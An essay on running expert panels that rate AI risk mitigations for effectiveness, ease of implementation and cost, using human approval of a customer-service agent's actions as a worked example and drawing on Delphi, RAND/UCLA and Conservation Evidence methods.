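Even the meaning of the business-as-usual scenario, in which existing practices continue, can change with its wording. MIT's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (GlobeNewswire, 2026), describes it in one place as current trajectories without additional intervention and in another as current trajectories "without mitigation". Existing practices include many mitigations, so a reader of the second phrase would picture a more dangerous world. "Trajectories" is also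 ambiguous, since it could mean that firms keep today's mitigations or that they keep adding new ones at today's rate.

An organiser can avoid most of the anchoring problem by describing what people do and leaving out how well it works. For example, experts can picture the mitigation from "A trained employee reviews each export". Adding that the reviewer catches 90% of dangerous exports would more or less give them the answer they are supposed to estimate.

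The best comparison is usually what the organisation would do without the mitigation. If the firm will train its staff whatever the panel says, the comparison should include that training, and the panel should rate human approval as an addition to it.

A mitigation's effect on its own can differ from its effect when a firm adds it to others. Suppose the outside test (B) reveals that the agent has access to records it doesn't need, and the firm removes that access. Human approval (A) then has fewer dangerous actions to stop, so it achieves less than it would have alone. Training (C) could instead make approval more effective by making the reviewers sharper. An expert who assumes that the firm already has B and C will rate A differently from one who assumes it has neither, and both may be right, so the item has to list the mitigations already in place. A firm considering buying all three also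 needs ratings for the combinations, since adding up the three separate effects can overstate the total.

### Rewriting "human oversight"

A catalogue entry for mitigation A might read "ensure human oversight of AI systems". Here is a version for a panel, with invented details to go with the invented firm:

> A company's customer-service agent can search customer records, send emails and change account settings. For twelve months, a member of the support team must approve any action that exports more than 50 customer records, sends personal data outside the company or changes someone's access rights. Reviewers have had one day of training. They see the exact action and the data involved, handle at most 40 requests a day and can refuse any of them. If nobody answers within an hour, the agent may not proceed. The comparison is the same agent over the same twelve months without the approval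 step. In both cases the company keeps its current access limits and activity logs, and adds no outside test or further staff training. The harm is a leak in which the agent's actions expose the personal data of at least 1,000 customers to someone with no right to see it, at a cost of about $5 million. Without the approval step, the assumed chance of at least one such leak is 20%.

The approval step is already running when the twelve months begin, so the panel doesn't have to guess how long the firm takes to set it up. Fixing the starting risk at 20% lets experts who think the firm is safer or more dangerous than that answer the same question about the change. Fixing the cost of a leak limits the rating to probability. If approval might also make leaks smaller, the organisers should ask about that separately.

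Detail of this sort also helps experts find flaws before the firm builds the system. For example, one of them may notice that an attacker could have the agent export 49 records at a time. Nobody would have noticed this if the mitigation had been described only as "ensure human oversight".

The disadvantage is that the rating applies only to this design, so if the firm later raises the limit to 500 records, it can't assume the estimate still holds. Long items also tire people. It seems sensible to include a detail only if changing it would change a knowledgeable person's answer. The limit of 40 requests probably meets that test, but the name of the database software probably doesn't.

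To learn how well the mitigation works as usually practised, the organisers could write a second version in which reviewers get a short email instead of a day's training and fit any number of requests around their normal work. The two items would otherwise be identical, so the difference in ratings would show how much the panel thinks careful implementation improves the mitigation.

### Shortening the list

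Rating all 2,206 mitigations in the repository on effectiveness, ease and cost would take each expert about 110 hours at one minute per rating. A realistic panel might rate twenty or thirty in full, so the organisers will discard nearly all the mitigations before the experts see them. How they choose which to keep may affect the result more than anything the panel does afterwards.

Keeping only the mitigations that come up most often could exclude practical ones. In the 2025 scan, testing and auditing accounted for 127 of the 831 entries and staged deployment for eight. Staged deployment means releasing a system to a few users, checking that it is safe and then widening access. A firm with a customer-service agent could easily do this, but it would be among the first mitigations cut. Saeri and colleagues themselves warn that frequency doesn't necessarily reflect importance.

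Starting with questions of fact is safer. The firm can drop mitigations that only a government or the maker of the underlying model could carry out, and those aimed at harms it doesn't face. The repository's coding by actor and risk makes this quick, but some codes will be wrong, so someone should read a random sample of what the filter removed. But even if the firm reads 60 discarded entries and finds none worth keeping, the true share worth keeping could still be as high as 5%, which is 75 mitigations out of 1,500.

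The next step is to merge duplicates according to what people do, because the names are unreliable. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests dividing testing and auditing by whether they happen before or after deployment, who does them, or what they assess. An external test before deployment and continuous internal checks would then stay separate, even if their sources called both "audits".

Experts could vote to shorten the list further, but unfamiliar mitigations tend to do badly in votes. In GovAI's 2023 survey, 26% of respondents said they didn't know whether labs should adopt enterprise risk management, the highest such figure for any practice. The researchers took this to mean that many didn't know what it was. If an organiser counts a "don't know" as a vote against, a mitigation can be dropped because voters don't recognise its name. To avoid this, the organiser could give voters a two-sentence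 description of each mitigation and count only the votes of people who say they understand it. The organiser could also reserve a few places on the final list for mitigations that were voted off, and let any expert nominate one by writing down how it would reduce the harm.

It is better to label mitigations by how far they have been tested than to exclude the untested ones. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, records whether each countermeasure has been proposed, designed or implemented, or evaluated. A firm could print these labels beside each mitigation. Keeping only the evaluated ones would exclude most new ideas, and a mitigation can be labelled "evaluated" even if the evaluation went badly.

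The organisers should also look for mitigations outside the catalogue. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) criticises the 2025 taxonomy for relying only on published literature, and adds categories based on what organisations did in real AI incidents. The larger repository also draws on frameworks, so it may well have similar gaps. The firm's own support staff will probably know of some mitigations that are missing.

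### Piloting the items

Before the first round, the organisers should try the items on a few people who resemble the panellists but won't serve on the panel. In a think-aloud pilot, each person reads an item and says what they are thinking as they work out an answer. The organisers mostly listen and note every assumption the item didn't state. Afterwards they can ask what the person took to be already in place, who they imagined doing the work, and what would have changed their answer. A remark such as "I suppose they'd have had the system tested first" shows that the comparison needs rewriting, even if the rating looks ordinary.

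Saeri and colleagues piloted their severity scale with six experts in this way. They found that their $10 billion threshold for a catastrophic financial loss was too low, because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. They raised the threshold to $100 billion, but the level below still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion did not fit any level. Because a correction can introduce a new fault, it is worth testing the revised wording on someone new.

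Six people will catch common misreadings and miss many rarer ones. If one expert in four would misread an item, the chance that at least one of six misreads it is 82%. The chance falls to 47% if one in ten would misread it.

Silent misreadings are harder to catch, but the organisers can test for them by giving people different versions of an item. Half of a slightly larger pilot group might see the approval item with 40 requests a day and the other half with 400. If both halves expect the same reduction in leaks, the think-aloud recordings should show whether they think workload hardly matters or skipped over the number.

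## Choosing the experts

Once the items are clear, the organisers need people who can answer them. The three ratings require different kinds of experience, and hardly anyone has them all.

### Who can answer which question

To judge how effective human approval of the agent's high-risk actions is, for example, an expert needs to know how customer data leaks in practice, including what attackers try and how often someone reading a request notices that something is wrong. A person who has investigated leaks at banks may know more about this than a famous AI researcher. People who have introduced an approval step and had to keep it going are well suited to judge ease of implementation, because that is a question about organisations.

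Cost depends on budgets and engineering. If a reviewer handles 40 requests a day and spends three minutes on each (an invented figure), approval takes two hours of staff time a day. An engineer also has to build the pause into the agent, and someone has to estimate how many customers the delays would drive away.

One solution is to run a separate panel for each rating, so that experts answer only what they know about. But the panels don't see each other's reasons. If a support manager tells the ease panel that reviewers will be swamped, the effectiveness panel won't find out. Another option is a single panel whose members skip the questions they aren't qualified to answer but can still read everyone's reasons. The drawback is that few people may answer each question. In a hypothetical panel of 30, perhaps 15 could judge effectiveness, ten ease and six cost. If a fifth of each group left before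 the last round, about 12, eight and five would remain.

For a single firm, it seems best to have one panel rate both effectiveness and ease. Cost is probably best left mostly to the firm's own accountants and engineers, because outsiders don't know, for example, what the firm pays its support staff.

The MIT Delphi used a single panel, with 34 to 163 raters per risk. Saeri and colleagues let experts decide for themselves which risks they knew about, and the experts judged themselves generously, claiming expertise in an average of more than eight areas out of 24. An organiser can apply a stricter test by asking about experience, for example "Have you helped investigate a data leak in the past five years?"

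### Recruiting them

The MIT study accepted anyone with either at least two years in a relevant role, such as a post at an AI research lab or policy think tank, or at least three substantive contributions to AI governance and risk. Of the 272 experts, 228 met both conditions. That rule suits a study of AI risks in general, but it would exclude a bank's leak investigator who has never worked on AI. The firm's rule should fit the harm and the mitigation, so it might accept people who have investigated data leaks or managed a team that approves requests.

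Organisers can then draw up a list of people to invite. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, built lists for four groups: computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. They found computer scientists, for instance, among highly cited authors and people who had written top-rated conference papers. Starting from a list lets organisers compare those who answered with those who didn't. But Murphy and colleagues were looking for prominent people whom policymakers were likely to consult, and prominence is weak evidence that someone understands approval queues.

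Referrals reach people who aren't on any list. The same project invited 172 people whom other invitees had recommended. It accepted them if they fitted one of its other categories or had enough academic citations, a test that excluded only seven of those who enrolled. But people tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do, so it might help to ask each expert to name someone likely to disagree with them.

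Self-nomination through a public form can find people unknown to the organisers and their contacts. However, organisers can't calculate a response rate for the form because they don't know how many people saw it and ignored it. Saeri and colleagues could track only direct invitations and referrals, where 163 of 826 people (20%) took part. If all 163 are among the 272 panellists, about 109 came through the public form or professional networks. Organisers should therefore report each channel's numbers separately.

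Low response rates are normal in this field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, had an estimated response rate of 10%. In the project by Murphy and colleagues, about 11% of the people on the policy list and 3.5% of those on the industry list took part.

In the MIT study, 79% of the panel finished all three rounds. At that completion rate, a firm that wants 25 people at the end would need about 32 at the start. It would need to send 160 invitations at a 20% response rate, or 320 at 10%.

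Paying experts doesn't prevent dropout. Murphy and colleagues offered experts $2,000 a year to complete monthly surveys, but completions fell by 23% after the first survey, though only by 4% after the second.

When experts drop out between rounds, the result can look like a change of opinion. Suppose 20 experts think approval would cut leaks by 50% and ten think it would cut them by 10%, so the average is 37%. If six of the ten leave, the average rises to 43% although nobody has changed their mind. Organisers can check for this by comparing the first-round answers of experts who left and experts who stayed, and can avoid it by reporting changes only for people who answered in both rounds.

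### How many experts, and how different

There is so little research on how to design an elicitation that organisers have to choose a panel's size largely by arithmetic. In the MIT results, the 120 experts' average of 21.5% for catastrophe from dangerous capabilities had a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%, or roughly five points either way. If a smaller panel's answers were equally scattered, the interval would be about 12 points either way with 20 experts and 16 with ten. Saeri and colleagues set ten as the minimum for treating a result as stable. That looks too low for estimates this scattered, but it may be enough for questions on which experts differ less.

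The interval covers only the luck of which experts happened to answer. A bigger panel does not remove errors that its members share, perhaps because they have all read the same papers. If each expert's error has a standard deviation of s, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of r, the standard deviation of the error in the average of n experts is

s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

If s is 20 percentage points, a thousand experts with a correlation of 0.3 have a typical error of 11 points, while ten experts with a correlation of 0.1 have a typical error of about 9. Nobody knows the correlation for experts on AI mitigations, but the formula shows why recruiting another hundred people from the same circle may barely reduce the error.

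Diversity helps when it makes people err in different directions. For any set of estimates, the following holds exactly:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

In a hypothetical case, approval cuts leaks by 40%. Two engineers estimate 50% and 60%, so their average is 15 points too high. Two support managers, who have watched reviewers get bored, estimate 20% and 30%. Their average is 15 points too low, but the average of all four estimates is exactly right. If the engineers had instead been joined by two people who knew nothing relevant and both guessed 90%, the estimates would also have become more varied, but the average would have been 72.5%. So variety is useful only among people who know something relevant.

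Choosing experts with different job titles may add little variety of opinion. Murphy and colleagues found that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts of AI progress, with differences that were rarely statistically significant. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compared five groups, from academic economists to the general public, and the median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Yet individuals disagreed a great deal. In Murphy and colleagues' study, disagreement between forecasters accounted for 51% of the total variation, and each forecaster's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. It may therefore be better to choose people with different experiences of the mitigation, including someone who has seen it fail. This is a guess, because neither study was about mitigations or shows which mix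 of people is most accurate.

### Who volunteers and who stays away

Two projects, one by Murphy and colleagues and one by Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), have published enough to compare the people they approached with the people who answered. The second, a 2024 survey on systemic risks reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, went to 303 people, of whom 76 answered.

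| Project | Group | Share of those approached | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | Ties to Effective Altruism | 14% | 28% |
| Murphy and colleagues | Staff of top AI labs | 18% | 8% |
| Uuk and colleagues | Industry | 17.2% | 7.9% |
| Uuk and colleagues | Non-profit organisations | 34.0% | 39.5% |
| Uuk and colleagues | Senior level | 33.1% | 25.0% |
| Uuk and colleagues | Junior level | 11.9% | 18.4% |

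Effective Altruism is a movement that tries to direct resources towards improving the world. Murphy and colleagues defined it broadly to include anyone working on AI safety or existential risk, so the first row is a rough sign that people worried about AI volunteer more readily.

Organisers usually correct for this by reweighting, which gives more weight to answers from under-represented groups and less to those from over-represented ones. After Murphy and colleagues did this, people with ties to Effective Altruism counted for 12% of the sample and lab staff for 16%. The overall results hardly changed, which is reassuring. But reweighting can correct only for traits the organisers have recorded. If the lab employees who answer surveys are more worried than their colleagues who don't, giving their answers more weight doesn't remove that bias.

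Organisers can also follow up with people who didn't reply. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the online version of a survey from the early 2010s, describes one attempt. A conference speaker had refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire", and the researchers worried that sceptics were not taking part. They picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email. Three replied, and all three expected human-level machine intelligence sooner than the average respondent in their group. Three answers can't settle much, particularly as the most determined sceptics were probably among the 25 who still didn't reply.

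Selection can also make a panel too relaxed about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of the audience at a Harvard talk, points out that people who choose careers in AI research may be inclined towards lower estimates of its dangers. It isn't obvious how worry affects ratings of effectiveness. A worried expert may welcome any mitigation, or may doubt that human reviewers could stop a capable agent. Asking panellists how worried they are before the first round, and comparing their ratings on that basis, would at least show whether the more worried ones rate mitigations higher or lower.

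### Stakes, specialties and regions

Employees of AI companies have an interest in the answers, because their employer may have to pay for a mitigation that experts rate highly. The interests are more direct in the case of the hypothetical firm. A company that sells outside tests would benefit if the panel favoured mitigation B, and a support manager whose team would have to give the approvals may prefer any mitigation other than A. A sign of bias is a rating that differs from everyone else's on the one mitigation in which the person has a stake.

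Excluding experts who have a stake in the results would remove their bias, but also much of the panel's practical knowledge. Uuk and colleagues surveyed just six people from industry, and acknowledge that they may be missing practical views on implementation and feasibility. It is usually better to have panellists disclose their interests before the first round, then publish the results with and without those who have a stake. With six people, though, only a very large difference would be distinguishable from chance, and publishing their answers separately might reveal who they are.

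Saeri and colleagues state in the MIT study's competing interests section that some panellists may work for organisations with a commercial or policy interest in AI. They argue that collecting answers anonymously and reporting them only in aggregate limits the influence of individual interests. Averaging does dilute one person's interest, but not an interest that most of the panel shares, such as wanting people to take their field seriously. Company interests probably had little influence in this study, because only nine of the 227 experts whose type of employer is known worked for a frontier AI company.

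Specialists may also favour their own field's remedies even with no money at stake. To check for this, an organiser has to have outsiders rate the same mitigations and see whether the specialists rate them higher. *Expert Survey* (2025), in which 53 specialists ranked research priorities in AI reliability and security, could not do this because the responses were anonymous. The MIT design did not allow the comparison for severity because it had no outside raters. Uuk and colleagues had every group of experts rate mitigations against all four risks and broke down the ten preferred mitigations by group, so readers can check whether specialists favoured their own field's remedies.

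A gap between specialists' and outsiders' ratings is hard to interpret. People who test AI systems for a living may rate testing highly because they like it or because they have seen it work. Their written reasons can help tell these apart, especially if the organisers ask each specialist to describe a case where the mitigation failed. Balancing the number of specialists in each field stops the largest group from deciding the ranking, but it doesn't show which group is right.

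Most panels on AI come largely from North America and Europe. In the MIT study, 167 of the 211 experts whose region is known came from those two regions, three came from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. Reweighting can't correct an imbalance that large. Giving Africa a tenth of the total weight would mean counting each of the two African experts as nearly twelve of the others, so a misreading by one of them could change the overall result.

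How much it matters where the experts are based depends on the question. RAND's US-based panel suited a question about what the federal government might do. The hypothetical firm needs people who know the countries where its customers and reviewers are, because privacy law, wages and willingness to challenge a manager vary between countries. If it can't find such people, it should limit its conclusions to the countries its panel knows.

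### Adding people with forecasting records

An organiser could also recruit people who have proved good at predicting events, whatever their field. Murphy and colleagues included 60 "superforecasters", most of whom had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. Superforecasters also seem to take more care than experts. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 minutes for the median expert, and superforecasters were nearly twice as likely to write more than 100 words explaining an answer.

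Saeri and colleagues chose not to use forecasters because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalists lack. They accepted that this might reduce calibration, and cited research in which specialists gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did. But Murphy and colleagues found that the two groups largely agreed in their forecasts of AI progress, with superforecasters expecting slightly less progress. The choice between specialists and superforecasters may therefore matter most for rare disasters.

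Forecasters' lack of specialist knowledge matters more when they rate mitigations than it does in most forecasts. Someone who has never seen an approval queue may not think to ask how many requests a reviewer handles, and a record of predicting elections doesn't show skill at judging cause and effect. But forecasters can read a briefing, and they are probably less attached to any particular remedy. A sensible compromise is to have a few of them rate effectiveness, give them the specialists' written reasons and report their estimates separately. They have much less to offer on ease and cost, because those ratings depend more on knowing the organisation.

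## Scales for effectiveness, ease of implementation and cost

The organisers must decide what form the panel's answers will take. Suppose one expert believes that human approval would cut the hypothetical firm's yearly chance of a leak from 20% to 12%. Depending on the question, she might answer "agree", 5 out of 5, a score of 70 or a 40% reduction. The firm can recover her estimate only from the last answer, but the others take less effort to give.

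### Five ways to ask about effectiveness

| Format | How she might answer | What the organisers can calculate | What it asks of her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a statement | "Agree" that approval effectively reduces leaks | The share of experts who agree | One quick choice |
| Labelled five-point scale | 5, "very large reduction" | Medians, rankings and the share of experts at each level | One choice, after reading the labels |
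| Score from 0 to 100 | 70 | In practice, the same as for the five-point scale | One number with no natural unit |
| Percentage points spread over outcomes | 20 points on a major leak without approval, 12 with it | The probability of each outcome, averages and differences | Several numbers for each scenario |
| Relative risk reduction with an interval | 40%, probably between 10% and 60% | Ratios, and the remaining risk for any starting risk | Three or four numbers, and some comfort with probability |

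In their 2024 survey on systemic risks, Uuk and colleagues asked experts how far they agreed that each mitigation would effectively reduce a given risk. Between 70% and 91% agreed about incident reporting, depending on the risk. These percentages don't show how much risk the reporting would remove. A mitigation that every expert expects to help a little can score higher than one that 60% of experts expect to almost eliminate the harm. Agreement ratings are good enough for a first pass through a long list, when the organisers mainly want to know whether a mitigation does anything.

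A five-point scale is ordinal, so its levels have a known order but unknown distances between them. Medians and rankings depend only on that order, but averages also assume equal steps, and the steps often aren't equal. In the MIT Delphi, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both had a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, yet experts put the chance of catastrophe about five percentage points higher for dangerous capabilities. On that scale, "substantial" physical harm ends at 99 casualties and "severe" harm runs up to a million deaths, so a single step can mean thousands of times more harm. Saeri and colleagues also warn that a level may not mean the same thing for different kinds of harm. They suggest a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer to 100 million deaths than to the one million beside it on the scale.

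Organisers can improve a five-point scale by tying each score to a range, such as "3: removes 15% to 30% of the risk", so that experts who choose 3 mean roughly the same thing.

A score from 0 to 100 is less exact than it looks. Conservation Evidence, a project that summarises research on ways to protect wildlife, uses such scores. Sutherland (2021), in *What Works in Conservation*, cautions that 100% effectiveness for road underpasses for bats is likely to have a different impact from 100% for restoring a marsh. A score of 80 also does not mean twice the effect of a score of 40.

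Spreading percentage points over outcomes can reveal changes that the other formats miss. Without approval, an expert might give 70 points to no leak, 10 to a minor leak and 20 to a major leak, and with approval they might give 74, 14 and 12 (invented figures). The chance of any leak falls only from 30% to 26%, but the chance of a major one falls from 20% to 12%, perhaps because reviewers interrupt some large leaks partway. The drawback is that each expert would have to enter 130 numbers for 25 mitigations, five outcomes and one shared comparison scenario.

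Asking for a relative risk reduction requires fewer numbers. If experts estimate that having reviewers approve an AI agent's actions cuts the risk of a leak by 40%, a firm with a starting risk of 10% could expect 6%, provided that approval works the same way there. The question should also accept negative answers. Leaks could become more likely if engineers rely on the reviewers and stop limiting what the agent can access, and a scale whose lowest level is "no effect" can't record that.

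Estimating the relative risk reduction with an interval is probably worth the extra effort for a shortlist of twenty or thirty mitigations. A labelled scale makes more sense earlier, when there are hundreds to sort.

### Asking for an interval

Kutej and Rass criticise single probability estimates because they show neither the possible range nor the assumptions behind it. Two experts who both answer 40% may mean "35% to 45%" and "anything from nothing to 70%". A four-step question brings out the difference:

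1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible reduction in the chance of a leak?
2. What is the highest plausible reduction?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true reduction lies between your lowest and highest values?

Organisers ask for the extremes first so that the expert doesn't settle on a best guess and then put a narrow band around it. Asking for each end separately, instead of the whole range at once, also seems to reduce overconfidence slightly, according to research cited by Hu and Simmons (2023). The suggested explanation is that people search their knowledge twice and find more varied evidence.

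Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested the four-step format on health experts estimating rates of infectious disease and on ecologists and biologists estimating populations of marine invertebrates. Two of their three studies, with 58 experts in total, suggested that the format reduces overconfidence more than a three-step version without the final confidence question. The standardised difference was 0.61, usually considered medium-sized, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true advantage could be tiny. Even with careful questions, the experts' intervals were too narrow, and across the three studies their 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time. Somebody could look up or count all the quantities in these studies, which is usually not possible for the effect of a mitigation.

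Because each expert chooses a different confidence level, the organisers have to put the intervals on a common footing before comparing them. A simple rule stretches each side of the interval in proportion:

adjusted distance from best guess = stated distance × (90 / stated confidence)

Suppose an expert gives a lowest value of 10%, a highest of 60%, a best guess of 40% and a confidence of 60%. When her interval is scaled to 90% confidence, the distances from her best guess grow from 30 and 20 points to 45 and 30, so the interval runs from −5% to 70%. The lower end implies that approval might make leaks slightly more likely. She may not believe this, so the organisers should show her the adjusted interval and let her correct it.

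### The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method

Medicine has a well-tried way of getting useful results from a coarse scale. Researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method to judge which patients should have a procedure such as heart surgery. The panellists, often nine of them, read a review of the research and rate the procedure for each type of patient. A 1 means that the risks far outweigh the benefits, and a 9 means the opposite. They then meet, discuss the ratings and rate again. The organisers classify the procedure by the median and by whether the panel disagrees:

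- appropriate, if the median is 7 to 9 without disagreement
- uncertain, if the median is 4 to 6, or if there is disagreement
- inappropriate, if the median is 1 to 3 without disagreement

In a panel of nine, disagreement means that at least three people gave ratings from 1 to 3 and at least three gave ratings from 7 to 9. Ratings of 1, 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9 have a median of 7, but the procedure still counts as uncertain, because a third of the panel thinks it does more harm than good.

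A newer rule works for a panel of any size. It takes the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings and counts the panel as disagreeing if that distance is greater than

2.35 + 1.5 × a

where a is how far the point midway between the two percentiles lies from 5, the middle of the scale. Suppose twelve panellists give three 1s, one 2, two 3s, four 6s and two 7s. The percentiles are 2.3 and 6.0, so the distance is 3.7. Their midpoint is 4.15, which makes a 0.85 and the threshold about 3.63, so the panel disagrees. The older rule requires at least four ratings at each end for a panel of twelve and finds no disagreement here. The median of 4.5 makes the procedure uncertain under both rules, but only the newer one shows that the panel has split into two camps.

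*SEaRCH™ expert panel process* singles out RAND's panels for the amount of research on their reliability and validity. The method has also been used outside medicine. In *ROMPER*, Grant and Smart (2024) describe a three-round online Delphi that asks experts to rate public policies on effectiveness and implementability and uses the newer rule to identify consensus.

For AI mitigations, the main weakness of appropriateness ratings is that they combine benefit and risk into one score. A 9 could mean a huge benefit with some risk or a modest benefit with none, so nobody can convert it into a reduction in leaks. Two of the method's practices are worth copying. Moderators tell panellists to leave cost out of their ratings, and some panels separately rate which appropriate procedures are necessary, meaning that it would be wrong not to offer them. Similarly, outside testing could be worthwhile for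 most firms without being necessary for all of them, and asking what firms "should" do tends to blur that distinction.

### Conservation Evidence

Wildlife managers have a problem much like the firm's, with a great many possible actions and patchy research on most of them. Sutherland, Taylor and colleagues, in *Building a tool to overcome barriers in research-implementation spaces*, explain how Conservation Evidence handles it. Panels read short summaries of the studies on each action and score three things from 0% to 100%, over two or three anonymous rounds:

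- Effectiveness is the size of the desirable effects in those studies.
- Certainty covers how strong the evidence is and how widely it applies.
- Harms are undesirable effects on the species or habitat in question.

A single badly designed study can justify a high effectiveness score, but a low certainty score then shows how little evidence supports it. The harms score distinguishes damaging actions from those that do nothing, since both would score near zero for effectiveness.

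The project takes the median of each score and converts the three medians into a category. Sutherland gives these thresholds:

| Category | Effectiveness | Certainty | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | over 60% | over 60% | under 20% |
| Likely to be beneficial | over 60% | 40–60% | under 20% |
| Likely to be beneficial (alternative route) | 40–60% | 40% or more | under 20% |
| Trade-off between benefit and harms | 40% or more | 40% or more | 20% or more |
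| Unknown effectiveness | any | under 40% | any |
| Unlikely to be beneficial | under 40% | 40–60% | under 20% |
| Likely to be ineffective or harmful | under 40% | over 60% | any |
| Likely to be ineffective or harmful (alternative route) | under 40% | 40% or more | 20% or more |

Experts then see the category and can object. If enough of them object strongly, the panel scores the action again.

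Most AI mitigations would probably be rated "unknown effectiveness", because so few have been properly tested. That label is accurate and distinguishes a lack of evidence from evidence that a mitigation fails, but a firm choosing among twenty "unknowns" still needs the panel's estimates of how well each one works.

The thresholds have two other gaps that an AI panel should close. An action with a harm score of 80% and a certainty of 35% counts only as "unknown effectiveness", even though the general description of the last category includes high harm "regardless of certainty of effectiveness". A separate warning for possible harm would fix this. The categories use only medians, so if half the panel scored effectiveness at 10% and half at 90%, the median would be 50% and the action could be rated likely to be beneficial. Adding RAND's disagreement rule would catch this split.

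Sutherland and colleagues concede that percentage scores could give users a false sense of precision, and they were considering broad groupings instead. None of the three scores covers cost, but the Conservation Evidence (2025) toolkit lists a separate tool for incorporating and reporting costs.

### What makes a mitigation easy

Uuk and colleagues let experts mark a mitigation as not yet technically feasible. At least 91% of the experts thought each of the 27 mitigations was feasible, so the option did little to distinguish them. The survey also left out most of what makes a mitigation hard to put into practice, because the researchers assumed that the law would require the mitigations, that companies would carry them out well and that competent regulators would oversee them.

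It helps to split ease of implementation into four parts, shown here with questions about human approval:

- Technical readiness: can the agent already pause and wait for a decision?
- Skills: does the firm have people who can recognise a dangerous export?
- Authority: can the security team insist on the pause if the sales department objects?
- Incentives: will the support manager set it up promptly if her bonus depends on fast replies?

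Organisers shouldn't average the ratings of a mitigation's parts, because one missing part can stop the whole mitigation. Ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 1 average 4, which makes implementation look fairly easy, but if the 1 is for authority, the approval step may never start. Reporting the weakest part and why it is weak is more useful. The experts can then give one overall forecast, such as the probability that the approval step will be running as described within six months.

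### What a mitigation costs and who pays

Cost also has four parts, and different people often bear them. For human approval they would be roughly as follows:

- One-off money pays for an engineer to build the pause and for the reviewers' day of training. The firm bears it.
- Recurring money pays for the reviewers' two hours a day. The firm bears this too, unless it hires nobody and leaves the support team to absorb the work.
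- Delay falls mainly on customers, who wait for a reviewer to answer. The firm bears part of it if they leave.
- Lost usefulness comes from reviewers refusing legitimate requests. Customers don't get what they asked for, and the firm gets less out of its agent.

The people who pay for a mitigation are often not the people it protects. The MIT panel judged AI users and other affected people the most vulnerable to AI risks, but not the most responsible for addressing them. Saeri and colleagues conclude that this leads to misaligned incentives. For example, the hypothetical firm pays its reviewers, but much of the protection goes to customers. A panel of the firm's managers may also rate a mitigation's cost too low because it is customers who have to wait.

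The organisers should ask about each part of a mitigation's cost in its own unit, such as dollars, hours or refused requests, and state who bears it. A rating of 2 out of 5 for "cheapness" doesn't show these amounts or who bears them. The rating also depends on the size of the firm, since a bank can easily afford a $50,000 outside test that could bankrupt a start-up.

### Why the ratings should not be added

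Many organisers will want a single total for each mitigation. Suppose a panel rates approval and staff training from 1 to 5 on each scale, with 5 always the best score. The panel also expects approval to prevent 40% of leaks and training to prevent 10%.

| Mitigation | Effectiveness | Ease | Cheapness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, human approval | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| C, staff training | 2 | 5 | 5 | 12 |

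Training scores higher than approval, although the panel thinks approval would prevent four times as much harm. A mitigation with no effect would score 1 + 5 + 5 = 11 if it were free and effortless, two points more than approval and almost as much as training.

The total counts one step of lower cost the same as one step of effectiveness, although nobody on the panel said they were equally valuable. The result also depends on how the organisers happen to number the levels. If they entered effectiveness as the percentage of leaks prevented and left the other ratings alone, the result would reverse and approval would win by 44 to 20, though that total would be just as meaningless.

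The total also counts some of the same difficulty twice. Approval is hard to implement largely because it needs reviewers' time, which also makes it expensive, so it scores three points below training on ease and another three below on cheapness. If the total included only one of those columns, the two mitigations would tie at 7. Organisers can reduce the overlap by asking experts to rate ease as if the firm had already set aside the money and staff, so that they consider only what could still go wrong.

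Robinson, Daoud and colleagues (2023), in *Policy options to facilitate cancer genomic variant data sharing*, surveyed 22 panellists about 52 policy options. They scored each answer from −2 (strong disagreement that the option was effective) to 2 (strong agreement), with no neutral answer, and added up the scores. One option had one strong disagreement, three disagreements, seven agreements and nine strong agreements, for a total of 20 out of a possible 44. Ten strong agreements and twelve "don't knows" would be a very different result but would also total 20.

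Robinson and colleagues then added a similar score for feasibility and a third for how often panellists ranked the option among their top three priorities. But panellists presumably considered effectiveness and feasibility when choosing their priorities, so the total probably counts both twice. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that the total doesn't show where the three measures diverge. For example, options that depended on the US Congress scored high on effectiveness and low on feasibility.

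Multiplying makes more sense than adding when the numbers have real units. For example, approval might cut leaks by 40% if introduced successfully, and training by 10%. If experts put the chances of success at 60% and 95% respectively (invented figures), and a failed attempt achieves nothing, the expected reductions are 24% and 9.5%. The firm can then compare these with the costs.

### When one opinion colours every rating

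Experts may not judge effectiveness, ease and cost independently, even when each has its own question. Under the halo effect, someone who likes a mitigation rates it higher on everything, so an engineer who favours outside tests may also rate them as easy and cheap. If the three scores are added together, one extra point on each raises the total by three, which is the whole gap between training and approval in the invented example.

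Organisers can check whether experts are simply rating how much they like a mitigation by comparing each expert's ratings with the panel's medians for the same mitigation. An expert may be doing this if she rates one mitigation more favourably than the median on all three scales and another less favourably on all three. But she may instead know a cheap and effective way to implement the one she favours, so organisers should read her written reasons before discounting her ratings.

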